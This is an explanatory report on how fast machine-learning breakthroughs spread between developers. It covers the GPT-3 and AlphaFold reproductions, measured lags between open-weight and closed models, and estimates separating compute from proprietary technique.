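# How quickly algorithmic breakthroughs in machine learning spread between developers

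## What does it mean for an algorithmic breakthrough to spread?

An algorithmic breakthrough is a new method that lets developers build more capable AI systems, or build and run them more cheaply. Such methods often spread to other developers. Google researchers described the transformer, a neural network design, in 2017, and most leading AI models now use it. Other discoveries were never published, so rivals had to infer them from a product, hire someone who knew them, or rediscover them. How long this takes affects companies' revenue. It also matters to governments and to people who worry about very powerful AI, because it affects how far ahead of the second developer the first developer of such a system would be.

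### Training, compute and weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Developers train the network by repeatedly showing it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages. In pre-training, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines this base model for use, with less computing and a lot of human labour. Inference means running the finished model each time somebody asks it something.

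All of this takes compute, or calculation, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

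When two developers use the same amount of compute, the one with the better model has higher compute efficiency. A tenfold gain in efficiency means the same result takes a tenth of the compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It estimated that reaching a typical early-2025 score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning would have taken 7.5 times as much compute at the start of that period. Because the paper estimated each company's own advantage separately, this figure comes close to measuring what had already spread, though it includes both methods that firms copied and methods that several firms found independently.

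### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers both the concept and its practical implementation. It excludes model weights, raw data and anything already public, such as the basic mathematics of training, unless a company has built it into something proprietary. The study sorts insights into three groups by the stage at which a developer applies them.

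The transformer belongs to the training group. Earlier language networks mostly read text one word at a time. A transformer uses attention to weigh all the words of a passage against each other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer reduced compute about sevenfold, compared with a gain of some 20,000-fold from all algorithmic progress over nine years. Because gains multiply, their shares are measured with logarithms. Log 7 / log 20,000 is about 0.2, so the transformer accounts for about a fifth of the progress, or nearly two years' worth.

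Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a post-training insight. People compare a model's answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. RLHF turned models that only continued a text into ones that follow instructions.

Speculative decoding speeds up inference in large language models, which normally need a full run of the model to generate each token. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes how a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single run. The large model accepts tokens from left to right until it rejects one, then discards that token and everything after it. A sampling rule ensures that the text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone. In *Fast Inference from Transformers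 via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) used this method to make an existing Google model two to three times faster without retraining it.

### Four things that can spread

When people say a breakthrough "got out", they may mean any of four things. One is the existence proof, which is the knowledge that something can be done. Another is the idea, which is the method in outline, as one researcher might explain it to another. The third is the working recipe, which adds the settings, code, data preparation and order of steps that make the method work in practice. Part of the recipe is tacit knowledge, which people have but have not written down. The fourth is the finished weights, which let anyone who has them run the model without knowing how it was trained.

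GPT-3 shows that developers can have the means to build a model without knowing that it is worth building. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of 2022 case studies by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, followed nine models of GPT-3's type. Before OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, DeepMind and Google's AI labs already had the chips, the engineers and the means to collect the data. They seem not to have known that such a model would be so useful, or that language models improved so predictably with size, until the paper gave them both the idea and proof that it worked.

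Publishing the GPT-3 paper did not enable every developer to reproduce the model. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time of Rethink Priorities' study. Meta succeeded with OPT-175B, but only in May 2022. Rethink Priorities estimated that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of weights, including skill at diagnosing problems in training runs. It also judged compute to be a bigger obstacle than expertise, so EleutherAI's failure may have had more to do with its budget than with missing know-how.

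Meta then offered the weights of OPT-175B to researchers who applied for them. This let hundreds to thousands of people run a model like GPT-3, though hardly any of them could have trained one.

A rival could also obtain an insight without the weights. Stealing a weight file gives the rival a capable model immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who had obtained the core of RLHF before its publication would have gained a way to improve every language model they trained from then on, but no model. The insight is worth more over several generations of models, provided the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use it.

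A rival that has the full published description of a breakthrough may still not know how much it would help. A recent example is Muon, a rule for adjusting weights during training that competes with AdamW, the long-standing default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a claim that Muon is about twice as efficient as AdamW, and lists the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek among its adopters. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found a smaller gain, with Muon needing 10–15% less training text than AdamW to reach the same result. The set-ups differ, so a developer has to run its own trials to learn which figure applies to its models.

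### What makes an insight hard to keep

RAND's study describes an insight by six properties. The first is size. A tuning trick can be explained in a few sentences, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorize. A second is access. A small team can keep some insights secret, but many techniques are useless until the engineers who run the systems also know them, and each additional person could leak them. A third is where the insight is recorded, whether in code, in documents, in the model's weights or only in an expert's memory. Often it is in several of these at once.

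Observability is how much outsiders can learn about a breakthrough from the product. Anyone could see that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, existed and did well, and RAND counts the concept as easily noticed. But a subtle change to the training procedure may leave no visible sign.

The other two properties affect how much a rival would want the insight. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models, chips or tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable, which ranges from weeks to years. It can end when a better method comes along or another group makes the same discovery.

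Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey, which makes valuable insights harder to keep secret. Their workshop participants thought that something like the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. This is the judgement of some twenty experts, not a count of actual leaks, but a finding by DeepMind researchers in 2022 supports it. They found that, for a given amount of compute, developers should train smaller models on more text than they had been doing. That finding fits in one sentence, yet Rethink Priorities estimated that it cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) analyses how such savings vary with the scale of training, which makes the finding more valuable to some developers than to others.

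### Lead and lag

The measured speed of spread depends a good deal on the starting point, so this report distinguishes four intervals. The secrecy period runs from a discovery until a rival has the idea. Reproduction time runs from then until the rival has a working system of similar ability. The discoverer's lead is the sum of these two intervals for the fastest rival. The lag runs from the first public system with a given ability until a follower matches it, and is usually the interval outsiders can observe.

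The table sets out the usual order of events, first for an invented case and then for GPT-3.

| Event | Invented case | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery inside the company | January | January 2020 or earlier |
| Announcement | July | May 2020 |
| Publication of the method | October | May 2020, in the same paper |
| First match by a rival | December | December 2020 (DeepMind's Gopher) |
| General availability | June of the next year | By July 2022 (BLOOM, a similar model with freely downloadable weights) |

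In the invented case the lag is five months, from July to December. The lead is eleven, because the discoverer had the method from January. It makes no difference to that total when the rival got the idea. If an employee let it slip in March, the secrecy period was two months and the reproduction time nine; if the rival worked it out from the product in August, they were seven and four. In general,

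lead − lag = date of announcement − date of discovery,

so a lag counted from the announcement leaves out all the time during which the discoverer had the method and said nothing.

Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI published GPT-3 about four months later than it could have. Gopher, a better model, existed seven months after GPT-3's publication. The lag measured from publication was therefore seven months, but if that estimate is right, OpenAI's lead was at least eleven months, because the discovery came before the paper could have been ready.

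A follower's delay in publishing can also distort the measurement. DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher for an estimated nine months, so anyone going by publications alone would have overestimated OpenAI's lead. Missing or late disclosure still makes spread hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how companies develop their most advanced models, and least of all about systems used only internally.

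We can instead measure the time until general availability, when anyone can obtain the breakthrough. For GPT-3, that took more than two years, over three times as long as it took DeepMind.

### Routes from one developer to another

Insights travel by several routes, and one method may take more than one of them:

- The discoverer publishes a paper, code or model weights.
- Rivals study a product's answers, speed and price, and work out how it must function.
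- Researchers make a small change to a known method and arrive at a system as good as the original or better.
- A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is known as distillation and passes on abilities without necessarily revealing the method behind them.
- Employees change jobs and take what they know with them.
- Somebody talks carelessly or steals the information, for which RAND's study catalogues 44 methods of attack.
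- A second group makes the same discovery independently.

Until Meta released the weights of its own model, developers usually built models like GPT-3 by making small changes to known methods. Rethink Priorities found no sign that leaks or espionage had played a part up to 2022, and little independent discovery. It guessed that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have needed about six months to either build a model as capable as GPT-3 or find the regularities behind it, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. The range is wide because nobody can test what would have happened without the paper.

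It is not always possible to tell afterwards how a developer arrived at an idea. Google's researchers first posted *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* in November 2022. At the beginning of February 2023, *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud et al., 2023) described a very similar method at DeepMind, which had the same parent company. The DeepMind group had two months in which to read Google's paper, but it could also have been working on the method already, so the dates alone are not enough to tell.

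Compute was the main obstacle for developers trying to build models like GPT-3. An efficient general learning algorithm, a hypothetical method that could learn any task about as well as a person and would need little compute to train, would remove most of that obstacle. How long could its discoverer keep it secret, and would that be long enough to matter?

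## How far behind are followers, and how much of the gap is secret technique?

Outsiders can rarely see a method pass from one developer to another, but they can test models and compare release dates. Recent tests put the best followers about four to eight months behind the leaders. This gap doesn't show how long the leaders' methods stay secret, because the leaders also have far more compute.

### The measured lags

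Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which a company runs on its own servers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The gap for each day is the time between the two dates.

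The result depends on how "clearly better" is defined. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, which is generous to the follower. If catching up instead requires a higher score outright, the average gap is six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked only at skill in attacking computer systems. It tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had released in June. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested it in simulated company networks, where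 a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On one of these attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have narrowed the gap. But this lag can be measured only for levels of ability that followers have already reached. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI does not treat its figure as a forecast of how long open-weight developers will need to match these two models.

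The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of AISI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on hacking, programming, science and mathematics. CAISI's staff used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, and then looked for the American model with the closest overall score. CAISI had earlier evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The table combines these results with others by Epoch AI, including two newer ones from its *Open-weight models*.

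| Source | Follower | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since 2023 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 evaluation | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
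| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap can vary a good deal with the choice of test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI found no real difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, and both scored about 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on this test. Developers can tune their models to public tests more easily than to private ones. Epoch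 AI gives this as one reason its estimate of a four-month gap may be too low. Another is that the leading companies do not always release their best models.

### Why a lag in capability is not a lag in methods

A developer's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, so a follower with less compute can lag even when nobody has secret techniques. Suppose, using invented growth rates, that the leader's compute quadruples each year and that methods known to everyone triple efficiency each year. The leader's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A follower that knows every method but has a tenth of the leader's compute would be ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years behind, or about 11 months.

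Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. In Epoch AI's data it scores 148, two points below OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and about eleven times as much, 6.6 × 10²⁵, for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If shared methods were tripling efficiency each year, they would explain a factor of about 1.7 over that time, leaving a factor of nearly seven unexplained. Moonshot may have had better methods of its own, chosen its training data well, trained on the answers of stronger models or tuned its model to the tests. On these figures, Kimi K2.5 made better use of its compute than GPT-5 did, so its lag is a poor guide to when Moonshot learned OpenAI's methods, if it ever did.

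### Separating technique from compute

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the two separately. They fitted one equation to the 809 models in their sample:

ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ cᵢ + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

The left side is the score y of model i on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for lucky guesses and converted to log-odds. Log-odds are 0 for a score of 50% and 1 for a score of 73%. They are useful here because each doubling of compute raises them by roughly the same amount, whereas percentages flatten out near 0 and 100.

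On the right, β₀ is a constant and cᵢ is the model's training compute, which the researchers calculated with the 6ND rule. They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model from 50% to 69%. The term δₜ represents progress shared by the whole field. It is the average advantage of models from period t over those from the first of three periods, with compute and developer held equal. The term νⱼ, which the paper calls "secret sauce", is the average advantage of developer j over a group of small developers. The term εᵢ is whatever remains for the individual model.

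Dividing any of these effects by β and raising 10 to the result converts the effect to a multiple of compute. The last period effect is 0.692, so the shared gain is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5-fold.

Developer effects explain 14–18% of the differences in score across the sample. Compute explains about a third, and almost half is specific to individual models. Compute matters much more among the best models, accounting for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88% of that of GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. The paper therefore attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to compute.

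That share is so large because compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between those two models, far more than any gain from technique. We can learn little from it about two rivals with equal compute, whose results could differ only through technique, data and luck.

Below the frontier, technique makes a large difference. Some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as the small developers do. Models from the same developer also vary widely, and after the equation accounts for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Outsiders who saw only scores and compute might therefore not notice a secret technique that made one model ten times as efficient.

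### Weak points in the estimates

The 61-fold figure is for Nvidia, which is not one of the field's leading companies. Converting the paper's coefficients the same way gives about 6 for Google, 9 for Anthropic, 10 for OpenAI and 13 for xAI. These four estimates differ by a factor of only about two, and the last three are very uncertain. The 95% range for OpenAI runs from roughly a fifth of the small developers' efficiency to about 550 times it. The evidence for secret techniques is therefore weakest for the companies most likely to have important ones.

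The compute figures are another problem. Leading companies rarely publish them, so Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. When they repeated the analysis without these models, compute still came out as the main cause of progress at the frontier. But the top model in this check was DeepSeek-V3, which they list at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token, and the higher figure seems to count all of them.

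Mertens and colleagues credit compute with 1.5 of the 1.8 improvement in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. If Epoch AI's figure is right, compute would contribute only about 0.5 with the same β. The finding that compute dominates at the frontier would then rest mostly on the outside estimate for GPT-4.5, and the paper's estimate that DeepSeek is just 2.3 times as efficient as a small developer would probably be too low.

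The main analysis uses a single test, on which the shared gain was 7.5-fold and the spread between models of one developer was 41-fold. On a set of hard mathematics problems, those figures were 11-fold and 186-fold. The data stop in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models because the researchers did not know how much compute those models used while answering. When the researchers included them, compute explained somewhat less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest cause.

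"Secret sauce" also includes good data, skilled engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers, not just unpublished methods. The equation gives each developer one constant advantage for the whole period, so if a company had a method to itself for six months before everyone else adopted it, the gain would be divided among the developer, period and leftover terms. The study can suggest that proprietary advantages exist, but it cannot measure how long any of them lasted.

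### Can copying make up for a lack of compute?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot keep up, at least at the frontier. This matters for Chinese companies because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

It argues that if a new method makes both sides three times as efficient, the developer with ten times the compute is still ten times ahead. Copying narrows the gap only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does, and large companies also read academic papers, study open-weight models and hire researchers from smaller rivals. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

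A poorer developer might instead invent better methods. Scarce compute gives it more reason to try risky ideas for saving compute, while a company planning a huge training run has more to lose from a failed experiment. But Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers will find new methods faster, because testing ideas also takes compute, some methods help more at larger scales, and richer companies can pay researchers more.

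Distillation favours the follower more clearly, since the leader has already paid for the stronger model. The essay's guess is that distillation could narrow a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. That guess rests on patchy evidence, as the essay acknowledges, and a large algorithmic breakthrough could overturn it.

All this assumes that more compute keeps improving a developer's position. If a method needed only 10²³ FLOP to train a highly capable system, a leader with 10²⁶ FLOP available and a follower with 10²⁵ could both build the system as soon as they knew how. The leader could still run more experiments and more copies of the finished system, but its tenfold advantage would no longer determine who could have one. Copying does little to close the gap today, but it would then be enough to reproduce the breakthrough, so the discoverer's lead would depend much more on secrecy.

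### Turning an efficiency gain into months

Suppose that a developer finds a method that multiplies its compute efficiency by F. Its rivals have the same compute but do not have the method. They make other improvements, which multiply their efficiency by g each year. They will have made up the discoverer's gain after t years, when gᵗ = F, so

t = ln F / ln g.

If the discoverer makes the same other improvements as its rivals, it stays t years ahead until they get the secret method. The table gives t in months.

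| Secret gain F | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 31 | 20 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a hundredfold gain corresponds to only twice as much time as a tenfold gain. The result also depends heavily on the rate g, and published data support very different values for it.

A value of 3 fits the long-run record. The 20,000-fold gain over nine years in *Algorithmic progress in language models* averages 3.0-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold shared gain between their first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the progress was far from steady. The shared gain had already reached 7.8-fold in the middle period, and their equation shows no further progress after that. For the ten major developers alone, the estimated gain is only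 2.2-fold, and the margin of error includes no gain at all.

The rate is higher when measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score. To score about 15% on MMLU-Pro, a Google model in the same study needed fifty times as much compute as a later Nvidia model. If that fall in compute took from January 2023 to the end of the data in March 2025, g was about 6, but if it took only 17 months, g was 16. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, or more than 60-fold a year.

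These rates are higher partly because they track the most efficient small model available at each date, while the 7.5-fold figure describes the average model. Developers have also made more progress at getting modest abilities into small models than at saving compute at the frontier. About half of the fiftyfold fall came from advantages held by particular companies. A rival working only from common knowledge would lack these, so a g of 3 or 4 is probably a better estimate for it. At 3.5, a tenfold secret gain gives a lead of 22 months, though a rival with good methods of its own would catch up sooner.

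Outsiders could observe a much shorter lag than this. If everyone's compute were also growing fourfold a year, the discoverer and its rivals would all move through levels of ability faster. With g = 3, a secret tenfold improvement would then appear as a lag of 11 months between released models, although the rivals would still need 25 months to make up the gain through better methods alone.

The formula also assumes that nobody else obtains the method. In practice, the lead ends when rivals make up the gain in other ways or get the method working themselves, whichever happens first. Suppose g is 3, and a rival gets the idea after six months and needs another eight months to make it work. The discoverer's lead is then fourteen months, whether the method gives a tenfold or a hundredfold gain.

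## How long did it take others to reproduce AlphaFold?

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good case for measuring reproduction time because compute was not the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-3 took. DeepMind also disclosed more about some versions than others, so we can compare how other developers did when they had an outline, a full description, or a description but no code.

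A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment takes months to years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 proteins had known structures, out of billions with known sequences. AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence and predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, part of a contest held every two years to predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å.

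### Working from an outline

DeepMind presented its results at the CASP14 conference at the end of November 2020, but did not publish the paper and code until 15 July 2021. In between, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second in the contest, built a system called RoseTTAFold. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features of AlphaFold 2 that they knew from the conference:

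- The network reads a multiple sequence alignment directly. This lines up the protein with its relatives in other species, and positions that change together over the course of evolution often touch in the folded protein. Earlier methods first reduced the alignment to statistics.
- It uses attention, where earlier networks used a method better suited to amino acids that are close together in the chain.
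- It has two tracks, one for the alignment and one for a map of the distances between amino acids, and passes information back and forth between them.
- A further network refines the positions of the atoms. Its design ensures that turning the protein around in space simply turns the prediction with it.
- All the parts train together, using the error in the final atomic positions.

Baek and colleagues did not know DeepMind's exact architecture, its formulas for measuring error during training, or its training techniques, so they tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the network. Their first success, a two-track network, did considerably better than their contest entry. They then added a third track for positions in space. RoseTTAFold works on the alignment, the distance map and these positions at the same time, whereas AlphaFold 2 works out the positions only after it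 has finished with the other two.

By 15 May 2021, RoseTTAFold was making predictions in CAMEO, a continuous blind test that uses new structures as laboratories submit them. That was five and a half months after the conference and two months before DeepMind's paper. Over the next five weeks, RoseTTAFold beat every other server in the test on 69 medium and hard proteins. The Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold accurate protein structure prediction accessible to all* (2021) reported that scientists submitted more than 4,500 proteins to its public server in about a month.

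### How close RoseTTAFold came

Baek and colleagues compared the systems by their TM-scores on the CASP14 proteins. To calculate this score, a program lays the predicted structure over the real one so as to get the highest value of

TM = (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²), where d₀ = 1.24 ∛(L − 15) − 1.8.

Here L is the number of amino acids in the protein, and dᵢ is the distance in Å between the predicted and real positions of amino acid i. A perfect prediction scores 1. An amino acid misplaced by d₀ counts half as much as one placed exactly right. Because d₀ grows with chain length, scores for short and long proteins are comparable. For a chain of 150 amino acids, d₀ is about 4.6 Å.

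Epoch AI estimated from the published chart that RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2. If all the amino acids in a chain of 150 were out of place by the same distance, that distance would be about 2.3 Å for RoseTTAFold and 1.5 Å for AlphaFold 2. In real predictions, some parts of a protein are nearly perfect and others are badly wrong.

Baek and colleagues suggested several reasons for the gap. Their hardware limited the size of the models they could try, and DeepMind might have had a better architecture or a better measure of error. DeepMind had also reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip after a database search. This last explanation now looks weaker, because Jumper and colleagues found after the contest that AlphaFold 2 was about as accurate, and eight times faster, without averaging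 over repeated runs.

A lack of training compute probably doesn't explain much of the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2, though this assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed. When another group later retrained AlphaFold 2, the model reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of the training time, so half the compute should have been enough to get very close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The remaining explanations are the limits on model size and the details that DeepMind had not yet disclosed.

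DeepMind's lead was longer than it looked to outsiders. The company made its contest predictions between May and July 2020, so it had a working system at least four months before the conference and at least nine and a half months before RoseTTAFold, which was still less accurate.

### Retraining the published method

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights and the code for running it, along with a long description of the method. It did not release the training code or all of the training data. Other developers could then run the model, but they had to rebuild the training procedure to train a new version.

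The company DP Technology may have been the first to reproduce AlphaFold. According to its own project page, *Uni-Fold* on ecosyste.ms, it released its system on 8 December 2021, less than five months after DeepMind's paper, and Uni-Fold was the first open-source project to retrain AlphaFold successfully from scratch.

OpenFold, from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University, took longer but is much better documented. The OpenFold Consortium's *Academic, Industry Leaders Form OpenFold AI Research Consortium* dates OpenFold's first public mention to 22 June 2022, just over eleven months after the AlphaFold 2 paper. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenFold* that the main training run took about 50,000 chip-hours on a cluster of 44 chips. That is about seven weeks of continuous running, so most of the eleven months must have been spent on other work.

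The retrained model, OpenFold, was about as accurate as the original. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the training data, compares the two on 90 protein parts from the next contest, CASP15. OpenFold scored 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6 on GDT-TS, the average percentage of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. The difference is well within the margin of error.

Even with the full AlphaFold 2 paper, Ahdritz and colleagues had to work some things out themselves when they built OpenFold. AlphaFold 2's training included a step called self-distillation, in which DeepMind trained a first model on experimental structures, used it to predict the structures of about 356,000 more proteins, and then trained the final model on both sets. Ahdritz and colleagues filtered the same database but got only about 270,000 proteins. They suspect that the paper describes one filtering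 step ambiguously.

A more serious problem was that some training runs stalled at a low accuracy for more than 10,000 steps. AlphaFold 2's main measure of error has a cap, and the procedure in DeepMind's paper applied it to every protein in nine out of ten training batches. Early in training most errors are above the cap, so the network learns very little from a capped batch. Of five test runs with this procedure, two learned quickly, two learned late and one never did. OpenFold's researchers then applied the cap to about nine-tenths of the proteins within each batch instead, and all fifteen test runs learned quickly. They never found out whether the stalling came from a mistake in their own code or from AlphaFold 2 itself.

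DeepMind's weights helped OpenFold's researchers in two ways. Each program could run the other's weights, so the researchers could check their version of the network against the original. They also used AlphaFold 2 to make the predictions for self-distillation, because training their own model for this step would have cost too much. OpenFold therefore learned partly from AlphaFold 2's outputs, and a rival with only the paper would have needed at least one more training run.

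Once the training code worked, the researchers found that the method needed surprisingly little data. A model trained on just 1,000 protein chains, less than 1% of the usual number, scored 0.64 on a measure of local accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median score of 0.62 at the previous contest, CASP13. The two scores come from different sets of proteins, and the count of chains leaves out the considerable structural information in the alignments. Still, the comparison suggests that the new design mattered far more than the amount of experimental data. A rival who understood the design could have built a useful model, though perhaps not an equal one, with a small fraction of DeepMind's resources.

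### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code. This version also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, which makes it more valuable to drug companies. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that hundreds of scientists signed a petition for more openness before DeepMind released the code. Even then, only individuals, non-commercial organisations and journalists could use the model.

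The restriction gave companies a reason to support copies. Baidu built HelixFold3, Chai Discovery built Chai-1, ByteDance built Protenix, and a group at MIT built Boltz-1. By late 2025, Drug Discovery Online (2025) listed Protenix and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, among the open-source alternatives.

Stephanie Wankowicz, a structural biologist who helped write the petition, told Science News that teams trying to reproduce AlphaFold 3 had "gotten close, but not super precise". Woody Sherman, chair of the OpenFold consortium's executive committee, blamed small tricks that DeepMind's researchers knew but had not put in the code or the paper, including technical settings for parts of the calculation. Sherman was promoting a rival model, but his explanation fits what OpenFold's researchers had already found with AlphaFold 2.

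The OpenFold Consortium released a preview of OpenFold3, its reproduction of AlphaFold 3, on 28 October 2025, nearly 18 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. Other teams had nearly matched AlphaFold 3 before then. The consortium trained the preview on more than 300,000 public experimental structures and over 13 million synthetic ones.

In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released an improved version together with the training data, and reported that in its own tests the model was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of prediction. It said the model was still weak at predicting how antibodies fit their targets, which it described as a problem for the whole field. In April 2026 the AlQuraishi Lab's *OpenFold3-preview* still listed full parity with AlphaFold 3 as future work, 23 months after that model's paper. The same page describes the first preview as the only model to have matched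 AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules, which suggests that the other copies had gaps too.

AlphaFold 3 was harder to reproduce for at least two reasons. It covers many more kinds of molecule, so a copy can match it on one kind and fall short on another. Teams reproducing it also began without its code or weights, so they could not check their work against the original the way OpenFold did with AlphaFold 2.

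In 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent as DeepMind, went further by reporting on a new drug-design system without publishing its method. Rivals trying to match such a system may also lack enough data. Robin Röhm, whose company Apheris helps drug firms train models together, told Science News that only about 2% of the public structures used to train AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 include a drug-like molecule. Drug companies have thousands more structures of this kind in private databases. Five of them have joined a project to train OpenFold3 on about 20,000 of these structures in total, without showing each other the data.

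### What made AlphaFold easy to follow

The table gives each follower's time from the disclosure it worked from. For AlphaFold 3, the starting point is the paper.

| What DeepMind had disclosed | Follower | Time taken | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2: results and an outline | RoseTTAFold | 5½ months | About 10 points of TM-score |
| AlphaFold 2: full paper, weights and code for running it | Uni-Fold | Under 5 months | None, by its developer's account |
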